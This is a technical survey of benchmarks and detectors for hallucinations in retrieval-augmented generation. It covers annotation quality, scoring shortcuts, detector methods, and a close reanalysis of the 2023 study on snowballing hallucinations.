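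Corpora have different rules for statements that are true but not supported by the source. In an example from the TRIVIA+ guidelines, a question asks about the release of *Toy Story 5*, and the answer calls Pete Docter the Chief Creative Officer of Pixar. That is his job, but the article doesn't mention it, so under the guidelines annotators should choose "Not Mentioned", which makes the answer unfaithful. RAGTruth's annotators would label the phrase a hallucination and tag it as possibly true. A FaithBench annotator could call it benign, and in RAGBench, GPT-4 could accept it as a well-known fact.

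The TRIVIA+ guidelines allow annotators to look up general terms and concepts, but not particular people, dates or events. This is a sensible compromise, because learning what a word means adds no new evidence about the case.

### Re-annotating RAGTruth

The labels may also be wrong under the corpus's own annotation rules. In March 2026, Yu and colleagues published RAGTruth-Enhance, a re-annotation of 2,675 answers from the corpus's test set. They had a language model judge every answer and kept the original label where the model's verdict matched it, after checking 70 such cases at random and finding over 98% correct. Where the two differed, two of the researchers reviewed the answer independently and settled their disagreements by discussion.

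The new labels differ from the old ones in 1,546 answers, of which 676 originally had no marked span at all. Together with the 1.68-fold increase in hallucinated answers, this implies that the share of answers with a hallucination rose from about 37% to about 62%, if no answer lost its original mark. Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans into four main patterns:

| Pattern | Added spans | Source | Answer |
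|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 1,367 (39%) | Turkey is the easiest place from which to enter Syria | Turkey is a "common route" to Syria for people joining a terrorist group |
| Wrong number or logic | 900 (25%) | An illness affected 100 people: 95 passengers and 5 crew | It affected "100 passengers and 5 crew" |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (18%) | A fraternity that sued for defamation would have to establish damages | The fraternity cannot demonstrate financial harm |
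| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 (8%) | The plaintiff is "Joe Doe" | The plaintiff is "John Doe" |

The remaining 366 spans (10%) fit none of these patterns.

Some of the additions are clearly corrections. The answer about the illness adds up to 105 people, and RAGTruth's rules use a wrong number as the standard example of an evident conflict. Two annotators could easily miss this error because both numbers appear in the source. The fraternity example is also an error, because the answer treats as settled a question that the source leaves open.

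The "common route" is more debatable. If a country is the easiest way in, many people probably go that way, so a reader could take the phrase as a loose paraphrase. A strict annotator would reply that the source gives no information about how many people use the route. RAGTruth's category of subtle baseless information seems to cover this case, so Yu and colleagues did not need a new rule to mark it, though they may have applied the old one more strictly. Generalisations and inferences, where strictness matters most, make up 56% of the added spans. Wrong numbers and interference from prior knowledge, where an error is usually clearer, make up 34%.

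The original annotators disagreed on only 8.2% of answers, whereas the re-annotation flagged a further 25% that had no marks. Random lapses would have produced much more disagreement, because one annotator would often have caught what the other missed. If each had independently caught half of the errors, they would have disagreed on twice as many answers as they both passed. The published figures imply that each annotator caught at most about 14% of these cases, though this is a rough estimate because the agreement figure is for the whole corpus and the re-annotation covers only the test portion. Both annotators must have passed nearly all of the newly flagged answers, which suggests that they either applied a more lenient standard or missed errors that almost everyone overlooks. The passenger count looks like an overlooked error, and the common route looks like a difference in standards.

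The new labels also call for caution. Yu and colleagues report no check by outside annotators, and they created the labels to test their own detector, which relies on a language model. They also used a language model to select which answers to review, so errors that models tend to detect were more likely to enter the corpus than errors they tend to miss.

Yu and colleagues report that the model flagged 1,546 answers for review and that 1,546 answers ended up with labels different from the originals. If both figures are right, the reviewers changed the labels of every flagged answer, at least in part. That would be surprising for an independent review of so many cases, even if the model was right to flag most of them.

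In RAGTruth++, an earlier re-annotation, two annotators working independently on 408 question answers and summaries raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. That is a tenfold increase, compared with roughly threefold in RAGTruth-Enhance. The two projects covered different sets of answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that they also used different standards for what counts as a hallucination. The original RAGTruth annotators almost certainly marked too few spans, but the number missing depends on how loose a paraphrase an annotator will accept.

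### How accurate annotators are

Chen and colleagues list seven properties that a corpus for testing detectors should have:

1. Its errors arose naturally.
2. People checked the test labels.
3. The task involves long source texts.
4. It also supplies training labels with realistic mistakes.
5. It contains both conflicts and unsupported additions.
6. The answers come from several models.
7. The material covers several subject areas.

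Chen and colleagues compared 24 corpora on these points, and only their own TRIVIA+ has all seven properties. This is unsurprising, since the same team wrote the list and built the corpus. By their count, RAGTruth lacks only the flawed training labels, FaithBench lacks those and long sources, and Mu-SHROOM lacks both of these and a test of faithfulness. The list omits span labels, which RAGTruth has and TRIVIA+ lacks, though the team acknowledges that other properties may be desirable.

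The labelling was hard, even for trained annotators. Eighteen annotators fluent in English went through two rounds of training, with feedback on systematic mistakes. After this training, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, their shared label was right 89% of the time.

If two annotators with 77% accuracy made independent errors on a yes-or-no question, the labels they agreed on would be right about 92% of the time. With four labels to choose from, as in TRIVIA+, the figure should be higher, because two annotators who were both wrong would often choose different labels. The observed figure is 89%, which suggests that annotators tend to mislabel the same sentences, a problem that collecting more votes can't fully correct.

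Chen and colleagues still collected more votes. For about a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, two more labelled it if they disagreed, and a further two joined if there was no clear majority. For the rest, the researchers used a statistical model of each person's errors to identify and drop the weakest annotators, and collected three votes per answer. Each answer took the strictest label given to any of its sentences, so one contradicted sentence made the whole answer unfaithful.

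Agreement on the cases with three votes was 0.46 by Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two people. That is much lower than the 0.83 that RAGTruth's raw agreement might imply, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The long sources probably explain some of the difference, because an annotator can easily make a mistake when checking that a fact appears nowhere in 90,000 characters.

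### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Missing labels lower the scores of good detectors. RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many flagged answers as the original corpus. Suppose it keeps every answer flagged in the original, and a detector matches its labels perfectly. Scored against the original labels, that detector would have a precision of about 60% and an F1 of about 75%. A worse detector that missed the same errors as the original annotators would score higher.

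Labels written by a language model can have the opposite effect and make a detector look better than it is. Many researchers save money by using a model's judgments as test labels. When Chen and colleagues did this for the TRIVIA+ answers, the model's labels agreed with the human labels only 74.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues then tested a detector that used much the same prompt as the labelling model, plus three worked examples. Its F1 was 0.69 against the human labels and 0.93 against the model's. The second score was higher because the detector repeated mistakes made by the labelling model, and these were counted as correct.

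The effect was smaller for detectors that worked differently. Scores rose from 0.675 to 0.763 for a method that compares several answers to the same question, and from 0.663 to 0.708 for the small trained model. Randomly flipping 15% of the human labels instead lowered every detector's score, to between 0.61 and 0.62, because random errors do not favour any particular detector. This effect is a serious problem for corpora such as RAGBench and HalluRAG, where a detector built on a GPT model may score well partly because its judgements resemble GPT-4's.

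Wrong labels in the training data did less damage. When Chen and colleagues trained their small model on flawed labels, its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the kind of flaw. Scores hardly changed for detectors given only a few labelled examples in the prompt. Random flips produced the lowest F1, and in discussing the experiment Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between random and systematic errors. These results don't support the claim in their summary that systematic errors, such as those of a careless annotator, hinder detection significantly, unlike random ones.

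### Guessing from the task

Even with perfect labels, a detector can score well on RAGTruth just by recognising the business descriptions. Dubanowska and colleagues measured how well such a detector performs using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated answer higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

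For their rule of flagging only the business descriptions, the AUC follows from the rates by task. In the test portion, Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 82% of business descriptions, 35% of answers to questions and 34% of summaries. With equal numbers of each, the rule flags 54% of the hallucinated texts and 12% of the sound ones. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the share of hallucinated texts that it flags and the share of sound texts that it passes:

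AUC = (0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71

ReDeEP, a leading detector that examines a model's internal activity, scored between 0.73 and 0.75 on the same texts. Two other detectors of that type scored 0.70 and 0.71, no better than the rule. Dubanowska and colleagues then scored one version of ReDeEP on each task separately. Its AUC was 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries, and 0.40, worse than guessing, on business descriptions. Most of its apparent ability to detect hallucinations had come from differences between the tasks.

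This doesn't prove that ReDeEP works by recognising the task, but the information needed to do so is certainly available to it. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama 2 7B, and it identified the prompts with JSON listings without error.

Scoring each task separately removes this shortcut, but HalluRAG has a similar one that remains even when its two kinds of prompt are scored separately. When the passage is unrelated to the question, almost any reply other than "I don't know" is a hallucination. Classifiers trained only on such prompts reached nearly 100% accuracy for Mistral-7B, and Ridder and Schilling acknowledge that the classifiers mainly had to recognise a refusal. On prompts that contained the answer, accuracy was about 70%.

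### Prompts, models and current rates

The wording of the prompt can change a hallucination rate as much as the choice of model. Ridder and Schilling found that Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 31% of its sentences with a short, widely used prompt, and in 16–18% with two longer prompts with instructions to rely only on the passages. But a compressed version of Llama 2 13B did worse with one of the longer prompts (20%) than with the short one (16%).

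Friel and colleagues found an even larger effect in a small trial with 100 of RAGTruth's questions. They fetched two passages per question by matching words and had GPT-4 label the answers. When they told GPT-4o only to use the passages, 29% of its answers contained a hallucination. When they also told it not to make up an answer, and to admit when information was missing, the rate fell to 8%. When they left the passages out of the prompt but still judged the answers against them, the rate rose to 95%. That last figure measures faithfulness to passages the model never saw, and many of the answers may well have been true, since these are everyday questions that GPT-4o could often answer from memory.

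None of these corpora measures the hallucination rate of models from late 2026. Their answers come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and RAGTruth-Enhance relabeled answers from 2023. The old rates can't serve as an upper limit either. Newer models may make fewer errors, but stricter annotators find more errors in the same answers, and re-annotating RAGTruth raised its measured rate by two thirds.

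## Automatic detectors trained and tested on these corpora

A hallucination detector takes an answer and its source passages, usually with the question. It returns a verdict on the whole answer, a score for each token, or a list of hallucinated spans. After the answer is complete, the detector checks only whether the passages support it.

Niu and colleagues score spans by counting characters. Suppose an annotator marks 40 characters, a detector marks 60, and the two overlap on 30:

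precision = 30 / 60 = 0.50

recall = 30 / 40 = 0.75

F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.75 / (0.50 + 0.75) = 0.60

Researchers add up the characters over the whole test set before computing precision and recall, so long spans count for more than short ones, and every character marked in an answer with no hallucinations lowers precision. In *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment*, Yamada and Arase (2026) found that only 4.1% of the characters in RAGTruth's test set, excluding the business descriptions, are hallucinated. A detector that marked every character would have an F1 of about 8% on this text.

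### Prompting a general model

The simplest detector is a general language model that is given the passages, the answer, and definitions of conflict and baseless information, and is instructed to list the hallucinated spans. Software then finds each listed span in the answer and marks its characters. If the list is empty, the answer is classified as free of hallucination.

Niu and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo on 450 held-out inputs, 150 from each task. They also tested two less direct methods. In SelfCheckGPT, the original model answers the same prompt three more times, and GPT-3.5-turbo checks each sentence of the first answer against the new ones. In LM vs LM, one model cross-examines another to expose inconsistencies.

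These are the F1 scores by response, in per cent:

| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every answer | 31 | 78 | 37 | 52 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, prompted | 30.8 | 77.4 | 37.1 | 52.9 |
| LM vs LM | 30.1 | 72.1 | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 43.7 | 74.8 | 40.1 | 58.8 |
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 45.6 | 78.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 68.2 | 88.1 | 59.1 | 78.7 |

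The first row is calculated from the test-set counts in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 943 hallucinated answers out of 2,675; it is not a published result. GPT-3.5-turbo was hardly better than a rule that flags every answer. GPT-4-turbo did better on questions and summaries, but on business descriptions it had a recall of 100% and a precision of 64.3%, the same as flagging all 900 would give.

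Across all tasks, GPT-4-turbo detected hallucinated answers with 97.9% recall and 46.9% precision, which implies that it also flagged about 60% of the answers without hallucinations. At the span level, its recall was 60.9%, its precision 18.4% and its F1 28.3%.

Part of the explanation is that marking one statement as a hallucination flags the whole answer. If an answer makes 20 sound statements and the detector has a 5% chance of wrongly marking each, it will flag the answer 64% of the time. The prompt also defines baseless information as anything the passages don't substantiate or imply, without showing how loose a paraphrase the annotators accepted, so a detector that applies the definition strictly can mark many statements. Some of the marked statements were probably real hallucinations, since the original annotators missed many errors.

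Newer general models have the same tendency. When Su and colleagues tested GPT-5 on RAGTruth, its average precision by span was 30% and its recall 71%. OpenAI's o3 was more balanced, with 43% precision and 63% recall. Both are 2025 models, and later ones may do better.

### Training on labelled spans

Niu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on the remaining 2,515 inputs. Given the passages and an answer, the model learned to write out the spans that the annotators had marked. After one pass through the data, its F1 was 78.7% by response and 52.7% by span. It caught 80.7% of the hallucinated answers, fewer than GPT-4-turbo, but its precision by response was much higher, at 76.9%. Fine-tuning mostly taught the model these annotators' standard for what counts as a hallucination, so it is useful to anyone who would apply the same standard.

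A detector doesn't have to write out its findings. Kovács and Recski (2025), in *LettuceDetect*, trained a small model to classify each token instead. They started from ModernBERT, an encoder, which reads a whole text at once rather than predicting it word by word. The detector works as follows:

1. Software joins the passages, the question and the answer into one input of up to 4,096 tokens.
2. The encoder computes a representation of each token in the light of all the others.
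3. A final layer turns the representation of each answer token into a probability that the token is hallucinated.
4. Software merges neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 into spans.

The larger version has 396 million parameters, about a thirtieth of Llama-2-13B's, and checks 30 to 60 answers per second on one graphics processor. Its F1 was 79.2% by response and 58.9% by span. Kovács and Recski wrote their own code for the span score because Niu and colleagues had not published theirs, so small differences in span score between the two systems mean little. RAG-HAT, a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, scored 83.9% by response but has no published span score. Luna, an earlier encoder, scored 65.4%, but it was trained on GPT-4's labels for other data, which put it at a disadvantage on RAGTruth.

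Su and colleagues asked whether a detector would do better if it reasoned before listing hallucinated spans. They first ran Qwen2.5-7B many times on each answer, with and without reasoning. Reasoning didn't help on a single try, but it made the best of many tries much better. Picking the best try requires the correct labels, so this result only showed that the model could sometimes find the right spans.

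Their method, RL4HS, uses reinforcement learning to make those good tries more common. The model makes 16 attempts at each training example, and each attempt earns a reward equal to its span F1. If the answer is sound and the model lists nothing, the reward is 1. The training algorithm then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

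Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage less likely.

This reward favours empty lists. The model earns the full reward for an empty list when the answer is sound, but has to find the exact hallucinated words when it is not. During training, the model learned to list fewer spans, and its recall fell. Reducing the reward for empty lists would not have fixed this, because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the change. Su and colleagues instead halved the advantage on sound examples. The average span F1 of the 7-billion-parameter model was 50.1% with ordinary fine-tuning, 54.2% with plain reinforcement learning and 55.9% with this correction.

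The table compares span F1 by task, in per cent. All scores are calculated at the character level on RAGTruth's test set, but Su and colleagues used a version with 25 fewer answers to questions.

| Detector | Questions | Business descriptions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, prompted | 32.6 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 44.4 | 45.7 | 36.5 |
| o3, prompted | 49.9 | 55.2 | 48.5 |
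| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | 58.2 | 53.5 | 38.8 |
| LettuceDetect, large | 64.4 | 60.0 | 44.6 |
| RL4HS, 7B | 56.4 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
| RL4HS, 14B | 54.8 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

RL4HS is clearly ahead on summaries. On question answering, LettuceDetect beats a reasoning model about 35 times its size, so neither approach is better on every task.

Reinforcement learning also helped only with locating errors. When Su and colleagues scored yes-or-no verdicts on whole answers, the 7B model had an F1 of 77.1% with either kind of training. They describe the learned reasoning as "genuine, faithful, and semantically grounded", but their examples are more mixed. In one, the model correctly flags a mention of a restaurant's catering services, which aren't in the listing, but writes little more than that they seem inconsistent. In another, it misreads a closing time of 23:00 as 9 pm and flags the correct time, 11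 pm, as a hallucination.

### Choosing between two answers

Niu and colleagues tested whether their fine-tuned detector was useful in practice by using it to choose between two models' answers to each of the 450 test inputs. One rule took the answer with fewer detected hallucinated spans and broke ties at random. A stricter rule accepted only an answer with no detected spans, and gave no answer if neither qualified.

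| Pair of models | Rule | Inputs answered | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B | Random choice | 450 | 52.4% |
| | Fewer detected spans | 450 | 41.1% |
| | No detected spans | 328 | 19.3% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Random choice | 450 | 9.8% |
| | Fewer detected spans | 450 | 5.6% |
| | No detected spans | 448 | 4.8% |

For the weaker pair of models, the strict rule cut the hallucination rate by 63% but left 122 inputs without an answer. On the other 328, both rules choose the same answer, since an answer with no detected spans always has the fewest. The percentages imply about 185 hallucinated answers under the first rule and 63 under the second. The difference equals the number of unanswered inputs, so nearly every answer that the strict rule withheld must have contained a hallucination. The detector was very good at recognising inputs on which both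 models had failed, but a real system would still need a response for those inputs. Niu and colleagues suggest generating more candidates.

### Reading the model's internal signals

Other detectors look at how a model processes an answer. Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025), in *LUMINA*, start from the idea that an answer is suspect if the model relied heavily on what it learned in training and little on the passages. They measure this in five steps:

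1. Run the model over the finished answer with the real passages in the prompt, and record the probabilities it assigns to the next token at each position.
2. Do the same with random documents in place of the passages.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities at each position, treating words with similar meanings as close together. This is the external score, E. A large distance means that the passages mattered.
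4. In the first run, convert the model's state at each layer into a provisional prediction. If the prediction settles only in the late layers, the internal score, I, is high. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is adding knowledge of its own.
5. Combine the scores for each token and average them over the answer.

The score for token t is:

H(t) = λ × I(t) − (1 − λ) × E(t)

The weight λ is normally 0.5. When an answer gives the Harrow Bridge's opening date, the real passage makes 1932 likely and random documents do not, so E is high. If the answer then mentions trams, the passage makes little difference to how likely that is, so E is low.

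The method misses some conflicts because E depends on the probabilities at a position, not on the word the model wrote there. If the passage makes 1932 very likely but the model randomly samples 1941, E is just as high as for the correct year. A further adjustment lowers I when the chosen word was improbable, so such an error can look even safer than the correct answer.

Yamada and Arase's detector has a similar gap. It hides each word of the answer and flags the word if it can't make a confident guess from the passages, but it never compares the guess with the hidden word. In a manual check, it missed 32 of 41 words in conflicts but only 12 of 71 in baseless information.

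On RAGTruth, LUMINA's AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 across four models and was higher than ReDeEP's on three of them. For Llama 2 7B it was 0.76, not far above the 0.71 reached by Dubanowska and colleagues' rule, which flags only business descriptions. Yeh and colleagues advise evaluating each task separately, because summaries tend to get low scores even when they contain errors.

Their results on HalluRAG look much better, with an AUC of 0.92 for both Llama 2 models and 0.99 for Mistral-7B. However, their published precision figures imply that each model was tested on only 79 cases, of which 20, 12 and 10 were hallucinations. The ten for Mistral-7B are too few to establish that the detector is nearly perfect.

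LUMINA needs no labelled examples. It can process an answer with a different open model from the one that wrote it, so it also works on answers from closed models such as GPT-4. CORTEX, by Furumai and colleagues, also uses a separate open model, but needs labelled tokens for training. It runs the model over the answer with and without the passages and subtracts one internal state from the other at each token. Because evidence can affect a word through an earlier sentence of the answer, CORTEX also calculates how much of the change came through earlier tokens. A small classifier turns these differences into a score for each token, and a final step smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to get the same label.

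Furumai and colleagues tested CORTEX on HalluRAG and RAGTruth. From RAGTruth they used only the answers to questions, so that a detector could not guess the label from the type of task. On these answers, CORTEX's average precision by token, a summary of precision over all possible thresholds, was 0.55–0.59, compared with 0.42–0.46 for the next best method. With one of the three reading models, smoothing alone raised the figure from 0.53 to 0.59, partly because annotators mark whole phrases. For whole answers, CORTEX's AUC was 0.89–0.91, about the same as the closest competing method's.

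Even these scores could partly reflect which model wrote each answer, because the test pools answers from six models with very different hallucination rates. Going by the corpus's published counts for questions, a rule that used only the model's identity would have an AUC of about 0.73. A detector might partly infer that identity from the model's style. Separate scores for each model would show how well the detector works without this shortcut.

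Flagging tokens to which the reading model gave a low probability did worse than chance in the same test, with a token-level AUC of 0.47. One reason may be that models are uncertain mainly at the first token of a hallucinated span, as Snel and Oh found. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary in meaning, can also miss errors that the model makes confidently as a result of an earlier one.

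A signal that works for one model may also fail for another. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, scored answers by how closely their sentences resembled the retrieved passages. Hallucinated answers from the Llama models scored slightly lower than sound ones, as expected, but those from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B scored higher. One GPT-4 answer about cleaning under laptop keys got a perfect score despite a hallucination, because its wording closely followed the passages. Fluent models could plausibly cause this reversal by embedding errors in phrasing borrowed from the passages. But the differences were small, and the reported rates imply only about six hallucinated GPT-4 answers in the test set.

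### Code and tool output

RAGTruth's answers are short prose, whereas many current systems write code or report the output of software tools. In *Beyond Document Grounding*, Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such answers, with 74,285 new examples based on code, tool output and structured documents. They started with correct answers and had a language model insert small errors, so they knew exactly where each error was. The code examples come from real bug fixes. In one, the only span marked as an error is "set_active_device", a plausible name for a function that doesn't exist.

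On the code answers, the large LettuceDetect model had a span F1 of 0.17. Prompted general models reached at most 0.22, including Nemotron-3-Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. A new detector with 2 billion parameters, trained on the benchmark's training data, reached 0.60.

The prompted models again flagged far too much. With a prompt written for the task, Nemotron-3-Ultra had a recall of 0.59 and a precision of 0.13. The models often marked the new code in a bug fix as unsupported because it wasn't in the existing files, instead of checking whether it followed from the request. Some also treated a function as invented because its definition was missing from a shortened file.

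Four other detectors, which judge only whole answers, scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on the same code. Half of these answers contain an error, so flagging all of them would have scored 0.67.

The gap between 0.60 and 0.17 overstates how much better the new detector would be in practice, because it had trained on errors inserted by the same process as the test errors, although in different code repositories, while LettuceDetect had not trained on any code examples. On RAGTruth, which both had trained on, the new detector was somewhat better by response (81.8% against 79.2%) and slightly worse by span (57.4% against 58.9%).

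The new detector's span score was lower on RAGTruth than on any other source in the benchmark. Its F1 was 0.87 on software documentation and 0.82 on Wikipedia pages, both with inserted errors. Natural errors, like those in RAGTruth, may be harder to find, but human annotators also vary in where they begin and end a span, which limits the score any detector can reach.

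## The 2023 experiment on false answers and the false explanations that follow

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether one error in a model's answer leads to others, which detecting the errors alone does not show. They asked models yes-or-no questions and examined the explanations that came with wrong answers. These explanations often contained a simple false claim, such as an invented factor of a prime number. When the researchers put the same claim to the same model in a new session, the model usually rejected it. They concluded that many of these false claims come from an earlier mistake in the text, not from a gap in what the model has learned.

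### The two conditions

Zhang and colleagues predicted that snowballing would occur on questions that meet two conditions. One is that the model answers before it explains. People usually reply to yes-or-no questions this way, and so did the models. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67% of GPT-4's replies and 98.40% of those from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Once the model has given a wrong answer, any explanation that fits it must also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues link this to exposure bias, which arises because a model trains on text written by people but has to continue from its own mistakes when it writes.

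The other condition is that the model can't work out the answer in one step. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, produces each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers. A layer can do many calculations at once, but it can only build on the results of the layers below it. The number of layers therefore limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence before the first token appears, and this limit is the same for easy and hard questions. A long chain of connecting flights is hard to follow because each stop determines which flight to look up next. A model can get round the limit by writing down each stop, since every token it writes goes back into the input for another pass through the layers.

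This argument draws on a proof by William Merrill, a co-author of the snowballing paper, and Ashish Sabharwal. The proof rests on standard conjectures about computation and, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, applies only to problems above a certain size. Their problems may be too small. There are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, the range they used, and a large model could memorise them all. No genuine route in their flight puzzles has more than two flights. The proof doesn't cover their third type of question, which is about US senators.

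The one-step limit also can't explain why the models did worse than random guessing, which would be right half the time. GPT-4 was wrong 83% of the time, so it must have been biased towards the wrong answer. For primes, the bias is easy to understand because about 89% of the numbers in that range are not prime, which makes "no" a sensible guess.

### The questions and the two-stage test

Each of the three sets has 500 questions, and within a set the correct answer never changes:

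| Set | Question | Correct answer | False claim that a wrong answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | Is this number prime? | Always yes | A factorisation |
| Senators | Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? | Always no | A senator who did both |
| Flights | Can one travel from this city to that one, given a list of 12 one-way flights? | Always no | A flight that is not on the list |

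The fixed answers make the false claims easy to find and check. In the flights set, for example, the 14 cities form two separate networks of seven. Each network has a starting city with flights to two others, and each of those has flights to two final destinations. The question always asks about a starting city in one network and a final destination in the other, so any route the model proposes must include at least one impossible connection. This set is the closest of the three to RAG, because the evidence is in the prompt and an invented flight contradicts it. Zhang and colleagues warn in the notes published with the data that copies of the flights set from before 27 May 2023 had a fault, but they don't describe it.

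In the first stage, the researchers asked each question without examples and had the model choose the most probable token every time. Whenever a model answered incorrectly, it also gave a justification. In the second stage, the researchers extracted the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims for the questions about primes and senators, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 30 cases they checked for each. They extracted the claims for the flight questions by hand.

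One of GPT-4's answers shows both stages. Asked whether 9791 is prime, the model said that it is not and that it factors into 13 × 751. But 9791 is prime, and 13 × 751 is 9763. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 9791 is divisible by 13, GPT-4 correctly answered "No", and it gave the same answer for 751. The factorisation therefore counts as a snowballed claim, meaning a false claim that was made to support an earlier error and that the same model rejects when asked about it separately.

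This definition excludes false claims that the model continues to accept. GPT-4 named Willis Smith as a senator from North Carolina who had attended Dartmouth College, and in the new session it agreed that he had graduated from there in 1917. Smith was a senator from that state but never attended Dartmouth. The wrong "Yes" may have led to this claim just as the wrong "No" led to 13 × 751, but only the factorisation counts as snowballed. The number of snowballed claims could therefore be lower or higher than the number of claims that an earlier error caused.

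### Results by task

The first version of the paper covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The version that Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024) presented at ICML, a machine learning conference, added the largest Llama 2 model. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered wrongly, and the share of those errors for which it later rejected its own supporting claim:

| Model | Measure | Flights | Primes | Senators | Average |
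|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Wrong answers | 82.0% (410 of 500) | 67.8% (339 of 500) | 30.6% (153 of 500) | 60.13% |
| | Claim later rejected | 96.6% (396 of 410) | 36.9% (125 of 339) | 64.1% (98 of 153) | 65.8% |
| GPT-4 | Wrong answers | 88.4% (442 of 500) | 74.8% (374 of 500) | 87.0% (435 of 500) | 83.40% |
| | Claim later rejected | 94.3% (417 of 442) | 92.5% (346 of 374) | 74.3% (323 of 435) | 87.03% |
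| Llama 2 70B | Wrong answers | 97.4% (487 of 500) | 49.6% (248 of 500) | 53.0% (265 of 500) | 66.67% |
| | Claim later rejected | 97.3% (474 of 487) | 86.7% (215 of 248) | 97.0% (257 of 265) | 93.67% |

Two of the GPT-3.5 figures here differ from the published ones. Zhang and colleagues print 98 of 153 as 68.6%, but it is 64.1%, which lowers the average from the published 67.37% to about 65.8%. The 2024 version repeats the original figures, and its abstract still has 67%. The count could be the misprint instead, since 105 of 153 is 68.6%. Or someone may have copied the percentage from the total for all three sets, since 619 of 902 is also 68.6%. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

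The differences between tasks matter more than the averages. GPT-3.5 rejected nearly all of its invented flights but only 37% of its invented factorisations, so most of its false claims about primes did not count as snowballed under the strict definition. It may have done worse on factorisations because checking a factor requires division, while checking a flight only requires reading a short list. GPT-4 did worst on the senator questions, where it accepted about a quarter of its own false claims.

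### Asking for the reasoning first

If early commitment is the problem, a model should do better when it works through the question before it answers. Zhang and colleagues added a standard prompt for this purpose, "Let's think step by step", to each question. GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500 and GPT-3.5's from 902 to 141, and neither model made any errors on the senator questions.

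Most of the remaining errors were still snowballed. GPT-4 later rejected its supporting claim in 20 of 21 cases on flights and 35 of 37 on primes, which gives the average of 94.9% that Zhang and colleagues report. These counts are small, and with 20 of 21, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 99%. GPT-3.5's published average of 44% is misleading because it gives two errors on primes, neither of which the model recognised, the same weight as 139 errors on flights, of which it recognised 123. The prompt still helped considerably, cutting GPT-4's snowballed claims from 1,086 to 55.

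One of the remaining errors on flights shows how a chain of errors can start in the middle of the reasoning. GPT-3.5 first wrote that there were three options from city E, when there were only two, and then listed a nonexistent flight as the third. In a separate session, it identified that flight as invalid.

The prompt did not help every model. Llama 2's average error rate was 66.9% with the prompt and 66.7% without it. Its error rate on the primes set rose from 49.6% to 73.4%, which cancelled out improvements on the other two sets.

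Zhang and colleagues then made the questions harder by combining three into one, such as which of three states had ever had a senator from a given university. Even with the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4 was wrong on 40% of the new flight questions, 70% of those on primes and 60% of those on senators. Having three parts to get wrong explains only a little of the increase. If GPT-4 had kept its earlier error rates on each part, it would have been wrong on about 12% of the flight questions, 21% of those on primes and almost none of those on senators. Zhang and colleagues read the replies and found that the models had gone back to committing to an answer early. GPT-4 later rejected its supporting claims in 78% of cases on average.

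The composite prime questions may be flawed. The printed example asks whether any of 2171, 2843 and 1289 is not prime, and 2171 is not, since it equals 13 × 167. If the data contain other numbers like it, the scoring treated some correct answers as wrong.

The main experiment used a temperature of zero, at which the software always picks the most probable token. Zhang and colleagues also tried raising the temperature, which gives less probable tokens more of a chance. At 0.9, GPT-4's average error rate was 81.7%, compared with 83.4% at zero, and GPT-3.5's was 58.5%, compared with 60.1%. The rates at which the models rejected their own claims also changed little. If the right and wrong first words had often been almost equally probable, more randomness would have pushed GPT-4's error rate towards 50%, so the model likely gave its wrong answers a high probability.

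Beam search was no better on average. It tracks several continuations at once (ten in this test) and favours the one that is most probable as a whole, so an answer with a bad first word can still lose to another. On Llama 2, the only model on which it could be tested, beam search reduced errors on questions about primes from 49.6% to 35.2% but raised them on questions about senators from 53.0% to 73.0%.

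### Whether "no" shows recognition

In the second stage, the correct answer to every question about a false claim is "no", such as "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" or "Is there a flight from city K to city G?" A model that always answered "no" would appear to recognise all of its errors without checking any of them.

The missing control is a set of true claims. The researchers could have asked, for instance, whether 9763 is divisible by 13, which it is. A simple measure of recognition would then be:

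recognition = share of false claims rejected − share of true claims rejected

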